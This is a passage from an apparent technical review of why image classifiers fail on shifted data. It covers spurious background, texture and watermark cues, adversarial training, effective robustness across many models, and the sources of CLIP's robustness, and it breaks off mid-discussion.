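Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on pictures from Xiao and colleagues' nine broad classes, in which the objects had been pasted onto random backgrounds. Accuracy improved clearly on new pictures with random backgrounds, on objects shown alone, and on objects pasted onto paintings. It improved only slightly on the ImageNet-R renditions of the same classes, even when they used all 45,000 training pictures. They explain that renditions differ from photographs mainly in ways other than the background.

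In a second experiment they tried to reduce the use of texture, again by refitting only the last layer. They used the stylised pictures of Geirhos and colleagues and compared the result with networks that group had trained in full.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Last layer refitted to stylised pictures | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
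| Last layer refitted to stylised and ordinary pictures | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network trained on both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Whole network trained on both, then on ordinary pictures | 20.5% | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |

The last four columns show percentages, and the final three are accuracies. Refitting the last layer to both kinds of picture raised accuracy by 3.4 points on renditions but only 0.9 on corruptions. Training the whole network on the same mixture raised accuracy on corruptions by 5.9 points, so most of that benefit seems to require new features in the earlier layers. The network in the bottom row has a slightly lower shape bias than the ordinary one but is more accurate on both tests, which is more evidence that robustness can improve without an increase in shape bias.

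These methods can also fail on a harder test of the background cue. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as jungle, desert and snow. In one version, most bulldogs appear in the jungle and most dachshunds on a mountain during training, but in the test all the bulldogs appear on a mountain. Over all six versions, a ResNet-18 averaged 63.1% accuracy with ordinary training and 63.5% with group DRO. The best method tried, which makes the network's features more alike across training sets, averaged 71.9%.

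The comparison with Waterbirds is not quite fair to group DRO, because Spawrious gives the methods less information. In Waterbirds, the training data labels which pictures break the usual link between bird and background. This version of Spawrious instead provides two training sets, in which the usual background appears in 97% and 87% of each breed's pictures, and the methods have to learn from that difference that the background is an unreliable guide to breed.

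### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Photographs usually contain several cues that could serve as shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted cues, to study this problem. Each picture shows a car in front of a background, with another object beside it, and the network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. A sedan might appear in front of an alley with a fire hydrant beside it, for example, and a truck might appear beside a cow. Each cue matches or fails independently of the other, so both are wrong in only 0.25% of the training pictures.

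The table gives in-distribution accuracy, followed by the points lost when one or both cues indicate the wrong type of car. The methods need cue labels, which the researchers supplied for the background, the object or both.

| Method | Accuracy in-distribution | Lost: wrong background | Lost: wrong object | Lost: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
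| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, only object labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last layer retrained, only background labelled | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last layer retrained, only object labelled | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

When group DRO had labels only for the background, the loss from a wrong background fell from 15.3 to 4.2 points, but the loss from a wrong object more than doubled. With labels only for the object, the reverse happened. The loss when both cues were wrong still shrank in every case.

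Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none in the validation set do. When the team laid a transparent watermark over every validation picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models they tested, the average drop was 10.7 points, and even CLIP lost 4 to 5 points.

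The carton cue probably explains only part of the 26.7-point drop. The ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by 7.6 points, which suggests that many of the new errors were predictions of other classes. Text across the middle of a picture also hides part of the object.

The team then tried to stop an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from relying on watermark, texture and background cues. They retrained its last layer on pictures with added watermarks, painted styles or swapped backgrounds. They also developed Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each alteration and one for unaltered pictures. A small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the layers' answers accordingly. The table shows the points lost on each test.

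| Cue targeted | Watermark added | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 53.2 | 5.7 |
| Background | 25.0 | 54.5 | 4.7 |
| All three, with Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 54.9 | 3.8 |

The trade-off between shortcuts is much weaker here than in UrbanCars. Training against texture increased the background gap by half a point. It also increased the watermark's benefit for cartons from 30 to 36 points, but the validation set has only 50 carton pictures, so the increase comes from three pictures.

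Training against the watermark cut the loss on watermarked pictures by about 20 points but did not reduce the loss on renditions. Targeting all three cues recovered only 1.3 of the 56.2 points lost on renditions. This is a weak test of the spurious-feature explanation, since the method changed only the last layer and did not completely remove any of the cues. But it gives no sign that these three cues account for most of the loss.

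A model can rely more on backgrounds than another and still lose less accuracy on renditions. A vision transformer with ordinary ImageNet training lost 50.4 points on renditions and had a background gap of 5.4. SWAG, a transformer of the same size, was pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures and then given a new last layer fitted to ImageNet. It lost 19.8 points on renditions and had a background gap of 10.4.

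### Why the remaining shortcut gets stronger

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a theory of this effect. It assumes a linear classifier in which each cue, whether the core feature or a shortcut, has a fixed strength. The classifier adds the strengths of the cues that point to the right answer and subtracts the strengths of those that point to the wrong one. Its answer is right if the total is above zero.

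Suppose the core feature has strength 2, the background 3 and the neighbouring object 2.

- With an unusual background, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the answer is right.
- After someone removes the object cue, the total for the same picture is 2 − 3 = −1, and the answer is wrong. The classifier relies on the background no more than before, but it has lost the cue that used to compensate for it.
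- With both cues unusual, removing the object cue raises the total from 2 − 2 − 3 = −3 to −1. The worst case has improved, though the answer is still wrong.

In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other groups. The classifier gets every group right only when the core feature is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since removing one cue always reduced the loss when both cues were wrong.

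Alavi tested the theory on bird pictures with two planted cues, the background and a watermark. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%. Removing the background cue raised it to 93.4%, removing the watermark cue raised it to 85.8%, and removing both raised it to 98.2%. But removing only the watermark cue lowered accuracy on pictures where only the background was unusual, from 91.9% to 86.2%.

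In another experiment, Alavi planted eight cues in small pictures of cats and dogs and removed four of them. On pictures where only the remaining four cues pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell by 42 points. In a version with four cues, removing all of them raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 71%, but refitting only the last layer of the ordinary network reached 19%. That network was trained from scratch and had never learned to recognise the animals properly.

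Planted cues are cleaner than those in ordinary photographs. Some groups lost 8.5 points even though the theory predicted they would be unaffected. Alavi also discloses that generative AI tools helped to develop the theory, draft its proofs and run the experiments, so an independent check would be useful.

If the theory is roughly right, removing one cue may bring little improvement either because spurious features matter little for that shift or because other spurious features still outweigh the core feature. Researchers can tell these explanations apart when they added all the cues themselves, but nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in ImageNet.

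### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Removing a spurious feature might also fail to help because networks can fail on different test sets for different reasons. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift between training and test pictures. In a correlation shift, a feature that isn't part of what makes the label true occurs in both sets, but its link to the label changes. In a diversity shift, such features occur in only one set, for example when the test pictures show places absent from the training pictures.

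They measure both for a feature z, where p is its distribution in the training pictures and q its distribution in the test pictures:

diversity shift = ½ × the sum of |p(z) − q(z)| over values of z found in only one of the sets,

correlation shift = ½ × the sum of √(p(z) × q(z)) × Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| over values found in both.

The inner sum Σ runs over the labels y, and both measures lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half the training pictures have grass in the background and half have sand, while 40% of the test pictures have grass, 40% sand and 20% snow. The diversity shift is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. Suppose also that cows make up 90% of the training pictures with grass and 10% of those with sand, and the rest are camels. In the test set, each background has equal numbers of cows and camels. For both grass and sand, the inner sum is 0.4 for cows plus 0.4 for camels, or 0.8. The correlation shift is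 ½ × 2 × √(0.5 × 0.4) × 0.8, or about 0.36.

Nobody has a list of the features z for real pictures. Ye and colleagues instead train a network to tell training pictures from test pictures, given their labels, and use the features it learns. Most of the datasets they measured show mainly one kind of shift. They also estimate a "non-trivial degree of correlation shift" between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, so spurious cues may contribute to the accuracy drop there after all. But the estimate does not identify a cue, and a difference in how people selected the pictures might also produce it.

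OoD-Bench compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed for unfamiliar data. Most of the methods beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift, diversity shift and correlation shift. On the four datasets with mainly diversity shift, ordinary training averaged 70.5% accuracy, and only one method did better, at 71.1%. Group DRO averaged 68.9%. On one of the four datasets, the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, it scored 36.8%, against 42.6% for ordinary training.

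In these tests, as in Spawrious, group DRO had less information than in Waterbirds. It could give more weight to training images from particular sources, such as one camera location, but it had no labels for individual cues. Its poor results therefore don't show that removing a known cue would fail.

Errors under a diversity shift may also come from spurious features. The camera-trap pictures count as a diversity shift because the test locations are new, yet cropping away the background cut the rise in error by about half. A network that relies on the background can fail when the background is unfamiliar as well as when it is misleading. But a diversity shift can also change how the object looks, as when a sketch replaces a photograph. A network that used only core features could still fail to recognise them in the new form, and reducing its dependence on backgrounds wouldn't help.

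### Adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training makes networks less vulnerable to fragile features, but it can leave them more reliant on other spurious cues. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarially trained networks often rely more on backgrounds.

They began with a linear model that predicts a number Y from a set of features X. Only the core features determine Y, but the spurious features are correlated with them. Training picks a list of weights θ, one per feature, and the attacker can change the features by an amount of size up to ε. For normally distributed features, the expected squared error under attack is

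c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where σ² is the squared error without an attack, c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁². The term ‖θ‖ measures how far an attack can move the prediction. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of weights. If the limit applies to each feature separately, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Without an attack, the best weights use only the core features. As ε grows, the weights also have to keep ‖θ‖ small.

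Suppose one core feature and one spurious feature both equal Y in the training data. If a model puts a weight of 1 on the core feature alone, an attack of length ε can move its prediction by ε. If it instead puts a weight of 0.5 on each feature, its prediction is the same, but the attack can move it by only √(0.5² + 0.5²) × ε, or 0.71ε, because the attacker has to spread the change over both features. If the spurious feature later takes the opposite sign, however, the second model predicts 0, while the first is still right.

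The result differs when the limit applies to each feature separately. The attacker can then change both features by the full ε, so the prediction moves by ε with either set of weights. Relying on the spurious feature reduces the attack's effect only if that feature has a larger scale than the core feature. If it equals 3Y, the model can give it a weight of ⅓ and ignore the core feature, and the attack moves the prediction by only ε/3. Moayeri and colleagues found both patterns in simulations with two core and three spurious features.

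They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two kinds of attack during training and five strengths of each attack. They measured the background gap on the nine broad classes. For Waterbirds, they trained only a new last layer and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The table shows how many networks had a larger gap than an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

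| Test | Trained against changes of limited length | Trained against changes with a limit per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Background gap, nine classes | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds, Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate overall, so the team also divided the background gap by accuracy on pictures with same-class backgrounds. In the strongest case, a ResNet-50 trained against changes of length up to 5, mismatched backgrounds reduced that accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. For the networks trained with a limit per pixel value, the evidence is close to evenly split, as we would expect from the linear model if backgrounds are not always the larger-scale feature.

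Adding noise to either the object or its surroundings gave similar results. As length-limited attacks got stronger, networks became relatively less sensitive to noise on the object. When attacks were limited per pixel value, sensitivity shifted the same way on a set of ten broad classes but not on Salient ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with so many classes, a smaller change is enough to make a background resemble that of another class.

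The linear model may not be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training makes networks depend more on broad patterns and less on fine detail. Backgrounds are often large areas of similar colour, so a network that uses less of the detail in an animal's coat might rely on them more.

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the networks on two shifted test sets. ImageNet-C corrupts both objects and backgrounds but leaves their usual pairings intact, and all the networks kept roughly the same fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on it. On ObjectNet, which breaks those pairings, the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction than the others. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that these networks lose extra accuracy because they rely more on spurious features.

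ObjectNet is weak evidence for this, because adversarial training may have made networks worse at recognising objects from the unusual angles in its photos. Their lower overall accuracy could also matter, since on ImageNet-V2 less accurate ordinary networks keep a smaller fraction of their accuracy than more accurate ones. If the same is true on ObjectNet, a fair comparison would need ordinary networks with the same ImageNet accuracy as the adversarially trained ones.

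In a final experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a spurious colour cue to CIFAR-10 pictures and measured its effect on adversarial robustness. They slightly raised the red values in pictures of five classes and the green values in pictures of the other five, and reversed the colours in a minority of pictures. They trained ResNet-18s on versions with minorities of different sizes and attacked them on test pictures with the same mix of colours as the training pictures. The more reliable the colour cue was, the more accurate the networks were under attack. The difference in accuracy between the most and least reliable cue was up to four times as large under attack as without an attack.

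They describe this test as contrived, and the cue helped only because it was still linked to the label in the test pictures. They also acknowledge that the backgrounds they studied may differ from the imperceptible features that others blame for adversarial examples. A network can rely less on those features and more on backgrounds, so their results don't contradict the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that fragile features cause vulnerability. The results do contradict the broader idea that adversarial examples and errors on unusual backgrounds come from the same reliance on spurious features, since training that reduced vulnerability to adversarial examples often increased errors on unusual backgrounds.

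## Comparisons across many models and training sets

Removing a cue from one network shows how much that network depends on it. To find out why some networks are more robust than others, researchers compare hundreds of them. Networks that are more accurate on images like their training data are usually more accurate on out-of-distribution (OoD) images too, so higher OoD accuracy may mean only that a network is better in general.

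### Accuracy beyond what a baseline predicts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two networks. Network A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while network B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two sets, compared with 5 for A.

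To separate robustness from general accuracy, they fit a curve β to ordinary networks. The curve gives the OoD accuracy that one would expect from a network's in-distribution accuracy. They then define

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is the network's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose ordinary networks that score 80% on the standard set score 68% on the shifted set, and those that score 90% score 80%. Network A's effective robustness is 75 − 68 = 7 points, and network B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points.

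A training method can raise a network's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on the shifted set. With the same invented baseline, ordinary networks that score 76% and 60% on the standard set would score about 64% and 50% on the shifted set. Suppose adversarial training takes a network from 76% on the standard set and 64% on the shifted set to 60% and 55%. Its effective robustness rises from 0 to 5 points, but its accuracy on the shifted set falls by 9 points. Taori and colleagues call the change in shifted-set accuracy relative robustness, and they consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

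### How closely the two accuracies go together

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks, including 78 ordinary ones, 86 intended to be more robust and 30 trained on far more data. Their baseline predicts a network's accuracy on a new test set from its accuracy on the original ImageNet test set. Among ordinary networks, it explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit). On ObjectNet, r² was 0.95.

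Most attempts to make networks more robust left them on or near the baseline. Robustness to artificial damage also poorly predicted robustness on new photographs. Across the non-standard networks, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 correlated at only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and several other tasks. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the paper plots it on a stretched scale, where the relationship is closer to a straight line. The table gives the fit of that line for some of the paper's tests.

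| Training pictures | Shifted test pictures | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a later re-collection | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar classes taken from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained networks | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

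Where the line fits well, it fits very different kinds of model. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture by finding the most similar training pictures, fall on the same CIFAR-10 line as deep networks. Training for longer, changing the size of the network or using only 1% to 80% of the training pictures moves a model along the line but not above it.

The linear fit is poor in several cases. Miller and colleagues traced the scatter under Gaussian noise partly to how the noise varies across pixels. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. There is no linear trend at all on Camelyon17, where models detect breast cancer in tissue samples and the test samples come from a hospital absent from training. Networks with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital.

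In tests by Taori and colleagues, networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. The slope changes there because ImageNet-A contains only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong.

Both measures of robustness are needed to interpret results on video. Taori and colleagues took groups of neighbouring frames that look alike to people and scored each network on the frame it handled worst in each group. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. But for the ResNet-50s among them, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so ordinary ResNet-50s still classified more of these frames correctly.

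### What a shared line means for spurious features

Comparing networks can't reveal a cause that affects them all equally. If misleading backgrounds lowered every network's accuracy by 10 points on some shifted test set, the baseline would include that drop, and every network would have an effective robustness of zero. The result would be the same if backgrounds had no effect and the pictures were simply harder to classify.

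Differences in how much networks rely on a cue can also stay hidden if they track accuracy. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks had smaller background gaps. If backgrounds matter on ObjectNet, that trend would make the line steeper without adding scatter around it.

The close fits are evidence against one version of the explanation, in which networks of similar accuracy fail to very different degrees because some rely on better cues than others. On ImageNet-V2, such differences in cues have almost no effect. The result for nearest-neighbour classifiers suggests that the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 doesn't depend on what deep networks in particular learn. Spurious features could still contribute to the drop, because a method that compares whole pictures also compares their backgrounds.

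Miller and colleagues also show mathematically how a line can arise without any single broken cue. In their model, the pictures of two classes form bell-shaped clouds around opposite centres. In the shifted data, the distance between the centres shrinks by a factor α, the spread of the clouds grows by a factor γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. With many dimensions, a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction follows

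Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α ÷ γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁),

where Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so that 95% becomes 1.64. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy drops to 0.7 × 1.64 = 1.15 standard deviations, or about 87.5%. One with 80% accuracy drops to about 72%.

Comparisons across many models weaken the case that spurious features cause brittleness. When a spurious feature's link to the label reverses, the data shift in one particular direction, and classifiers that rely on the feature to different degrees would lose different amounts of accuracy. Miller and colleagues note that, in their theoretical model, the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets can break when someone chooses the direction of the shift with knowledge of the classifiers. The nearly perfect linear relationship for ImageNet-V2 therefore looks more like the result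 of a general increase in difficulty than the loss of one cue that networks rely on to different degrees. This is only suggestive, because the theoretical model is very different from real photographs.

The Camelyon17 results are closer to what the spurious-feature explanation predicts. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so networks that are equally accurate at familiar hospitals may differ greatly in how much they rely on cues that still work at a new one. Varying the training images strongly reduced the scatter in accuracy, but Miller and colleagues didn't identify which cues the failing networks used.

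They also tested whether fitting the original data causes part of the drop in accuracy. They ran ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without any training on CIFAR-10, limiting the answers to the matching classes. These networks could not learn patterns peculiar to CIFAR-10, and their accuracies on the two sets were closer together. But they still did worse on CIFAR-10.2, although people do about equally well on both. The drop thus seems to come partly from patterns learned in training, which may include spurious ones, and partly from pictures that are harder for current methods.

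### Hypotheses that survived tests on several shifts

A line fitted to results on one test set can hide differences between kinds of shift. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues tested four popular remedies on corrupted pictures, renditions, blurry photographs from the web, and clothing photographs that differ from the training set in zoom, viewpoint and how much of the garment is visible. They summarised the results roughly as follows.

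| Remedy | Corruptions | Blurry photographs | Renditions | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks | Helped | Helped | Helped | No clear help |
| Self-attention layers | Helped | Helped | No clear help | No clear help |
| More varied alterations of training pictures | Helped | Helped | Helped | No clear help |
| Pretraining on more data | Helped | Helped | No clear help | No clear help |

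On the clothing photographs, the ordinary network's precision score (out of 100) fell from 77.6 to an average of 55.1. The remedies raised that average to between 55.3 and 58.3, and most of those gains came with similar gains on familiar pictures.

The team used these results to judge three broader hypotheses. They rejected the idea that only in-distribution accuracy matters, because some methods improved accuracy on renditions far more than on ordinary photographs. They also rejected the claim that success on artificial corruptions reveals nothing about natural shifts, since every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs. They did not reject the hypothesis that networks fail because they depend on texture. Ordinary networks do badly on renditions, whose textures are unusual, and distorting the textures of training pictures recovers some of the lost accuracy.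 *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which reviews seven hypotheses including these, likewise finds the most support for texture bias.

Taori and colleagues agree with this group on most of the measurements, despite the apparent contradiction. The disagreement is mostly about which test set to generalise from. When Taori and colleagues applied their own measure to ImageNet-R, the best combination of alterations to training pictures had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Such alterations help with renditions but do little for ImageNet-V2.

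Passing these tests doesn't show that texture is the main cause of brittleness. With that same combination, Hendrycks and colleagues reduced the gap between ordinary photographs and renditions from 56.0 to 45.2 points, leaving about four fifths of it. The alterations also change colours, contrast and contours. Mummadi and colleagues' edge-map experiments showed that varied training pictures can improve robustness for reasons other than shape.

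Texture also can't explain why a ResNet-50's error rate doubled on French shopfronts but rose by less than 1.5 points on pictures taken with an older camera or in earlier years. Buildings and shopfront designs look different in France, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that robustness involves more than texture bias.

### Three biases in 48 networks

Architectures differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell whether a bias such as texture preference is responsible for their robustness. Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper reduced this problem in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained. All were trained on ImageNet without outside data. They include a baseline, 15 adversarially trained networks, 12 trained on altered images, 3 trained with stylised images, 6 pretrained without labels, 10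 trained with modern recipes, and one whose filters stayed random.

They measured three biases that distinguish networks from people.

- Shape bias is the usual share of shape answers on the cue-conflict images.
- Frequency bias is the accuracy on pictures that keep only low or only high frequencies, divided by accuracy on the complete pictures. They averaged it over several cut-offs.
- The critical band is the range of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition. In people it is about one octave wide, and in networks it is much wider.

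They compared these with average accuracy on four kinds of test. The in-distribution tests were the ImageNet validation set, a relabelled version of it and ImageNet-V2. The robustness tests combined two sets of corruptions with ImageNet-A, and the concept tests combined renditions, sketches and stylised pictures. For the adversarial test, they attacked the validation pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 0.5/255.

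The table shows Gavrikov and Keuper's rank correlations over all 48 networks. A value of 1 means that the networks rank in the same order by bias and by accuracy, −1 means that the two orders are opposite, and 0 marks any result that was not statistically significant.

| Kind of test | Shape bias | Low-frequency bias | High-frequency bias | Width of critical band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | −0.76 | 0 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
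| Corruptions and ImageNet-A | −0.53 | 0 | 0.79 | −0.76 |
| Renditions, sketches, stylised | 0 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| Adversarial | 0.47 | 0.73 | −0.40 | 0.49 |

No single bias predicts performance on all four tests. Networks with a stronger shape bias are less accurate on familiar pictures, the opposite of what one would expect if making networks more like people improved them in general. High-frequency bias is the best predictor outside the adversarial test, but even the network with the strongest such bias recognised only about 9% of pictures from high frequencies alone. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that some of this advantage may come from shortcuts in the data. The centre of the critical band did not correlate significantly with anything.

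The correlations also change with the type of training. Among the 33 networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated with accuracy on the concept tests at 0.41 and did not correlate with accuracy on the robustness tests. Among the 15 adversarially trained networks, shape bias correlated with accuracy on the robustness tests at −0.91.

For those 15 networks, results on the concept and adversarial tests rise with shape bias, peak at about 0.5 and then fall, a pattern that a rank correlation misses. The peak appears in the five networks trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. These figures come from Gavrikov and Keuper's full list of results.

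| Largest change in training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on renditions | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.21 | 76.2% | 36.2% | 18.4% |
| 0.5/255 | 0.37 | 73.7% | 39.4% | 65.1% |
| 1/255 | 0.45 | 72.0% | 41.0% | 66.4% |
| 2/255 | 0.54 | 69.1% | 39.3% | 65.3% |
| 4/255 | 0.62 | 63.9% | 38.9% | 61.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.72 | 54.5% | 34.8% | 52.6% |

Shape bias rises here with the strength of the attack used in training, and stronger training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The network trained at 8/255 loses only 2 points under the test attack, but it starts from 54.5%. The best shape bias, 0.5, may just mark the point beyond which stronger training loses more accuracy on clean pictures than it saves under attack, so this result doesn't establish 0.5 as the ideal balance of shape and texture.

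Another limitation is that Gavrikov and Keuper correlated the biases with plain accuracy rather than effective robustness. A network trained only on stylised pictures has a shape bias of 0.81 and gets 40.2% of renditions right, while one trained with a modern recipe has a shape bias of 0.17 and gets 41.6% right. Shape bias seems to make no difference by this measure, but the stylised network scores only 60.2% on ImageNet, compared with 80.3% for the other, so the stylised network does far better on renditions than its general accuracy would suggest. Shape bias might help with renditions but hurt accuracy overall, in which case the two effects could cancel in the averages.

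On ImageNet-A, only networks with a strong texture bias did noticeably better than the rest. This is surprising because the set is meant to leave out pictures with simple spurious cues, so a preference for texture might be expected to hurt. Texture bias wasn't enough by itself, since the most texture-biased network (shape bias 0.13) scored 10.4 points below the best one (shape bias 0.17). Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the misleading cues in ImageNet-A have more to do with shape.

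*Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) reaches a different conclusion by measuring how strongly a network associates particular textures with particular objects. It reports that over 90% of these natural adversarial examples contain textures that don't match the texture the network learned for the true label. Both findings could be right, because a network may be misled by texture in the pictures it gets wrong and still need texture to get others right. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret without the same figure for correctly classified photographs, since pictures chosen because networks fail on them are likely to contain unusual textures.

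The study shows only correlations. Its adversarially trained networks are nearly identical apart from the attack used in training, so they aren't 15 independent pieces of evidence. Gavrikov and Keuper also plotted some vision transformers, but their main analysis used one architecture and one dataset, and they warn that the results may apply only to ImageNet. Within those limits, the comparison is evidence against attributing all kinds of brittleness to a preference for texture or fine detail.

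### Why CLIP is more robust

Training on different data produced the most consistent departures from the baseline. Taori and colleagues found that a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on the shifted photographs, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. More data alone wasn't enough to improve effective robustness, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google pictures had −0.2. Training on half, a quarter or as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

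CLIP departs much further from the baseline, losing about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, where most ImageNet networks lose 12. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*: the size of the training set, the kinds of picture in it, the use of captions in training, the use of text descriptions of the classes at test time, and the loss function that matches pictures with captions.

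To isolate the effect of captions, the team needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training pictures. For 94% of these, the text contained the class name. They then trained one ResNet-50 on the pictures and text with CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures and their class labels. The caption-trained network roughly followed the line of ordinary ImageNet networks, so captions alone did not improve robustness.

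Fang and colleagues also trained a network on 15 million captioned web pictures without using any text, then gave it class labels by searching the captions for class names. It came close to the accuracy of CLIP training on the same pictures without using a language model. They conclude that the kinds of picture in the training set explain nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on a wide range of pictures that lack consistent labels.

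The comparison is limited because the best caption-trained network reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, far below the CLIP models whose robustness needed explaining, and captions might matter more when there are hundreds of millions of them. The finding also doesn't show which property of CLIP's training images improves robustness. They might show objects in more settings, so that spurious cues predict the label less well, or they might include the kinds of images that appear in the tests.

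### Whether the training set already contains the test

Under the second possibility, the robustness would be partly an illusion. Sketches and paintings are out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, whose makers deliberately excluded them, but not for one trained on images from across the web. Effective robustness doesn't account for this difference, because its baseline comes from networks trained on ImageNet.

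Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures used to train open versions of CLIP. They measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing a CLIP network's internal descriptions of them, which reflect both content and style. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch test pictures had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. The pattern was reversed for ImageNet's validation pictures, of which 0.14% had near-duplicates in LAION-400M and 2.67% in the ImageNet training set.

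CLIP was more accurate on sketches that resembled images in LAION. It correctly classified about 35% of the sketches with nothing similar in LAION and up to 69% of those with duplicates. The duplicates contribute little to overall accuracy, since raising accuracy from 35% to 69% on 3.1% of the sketches adds about one percentage point. The larger question is how much of CLIP's accuracy comes from the many training images that are similar but not copies.

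For each test picture, the team therefore found the most similar picture in the ImageNet training set and deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar to the test picture. For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a lighthouse had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION picture whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. The remaining collection was no closer to any test picture than ImageNet is. They then trained CLIP again from scratch on this collection.

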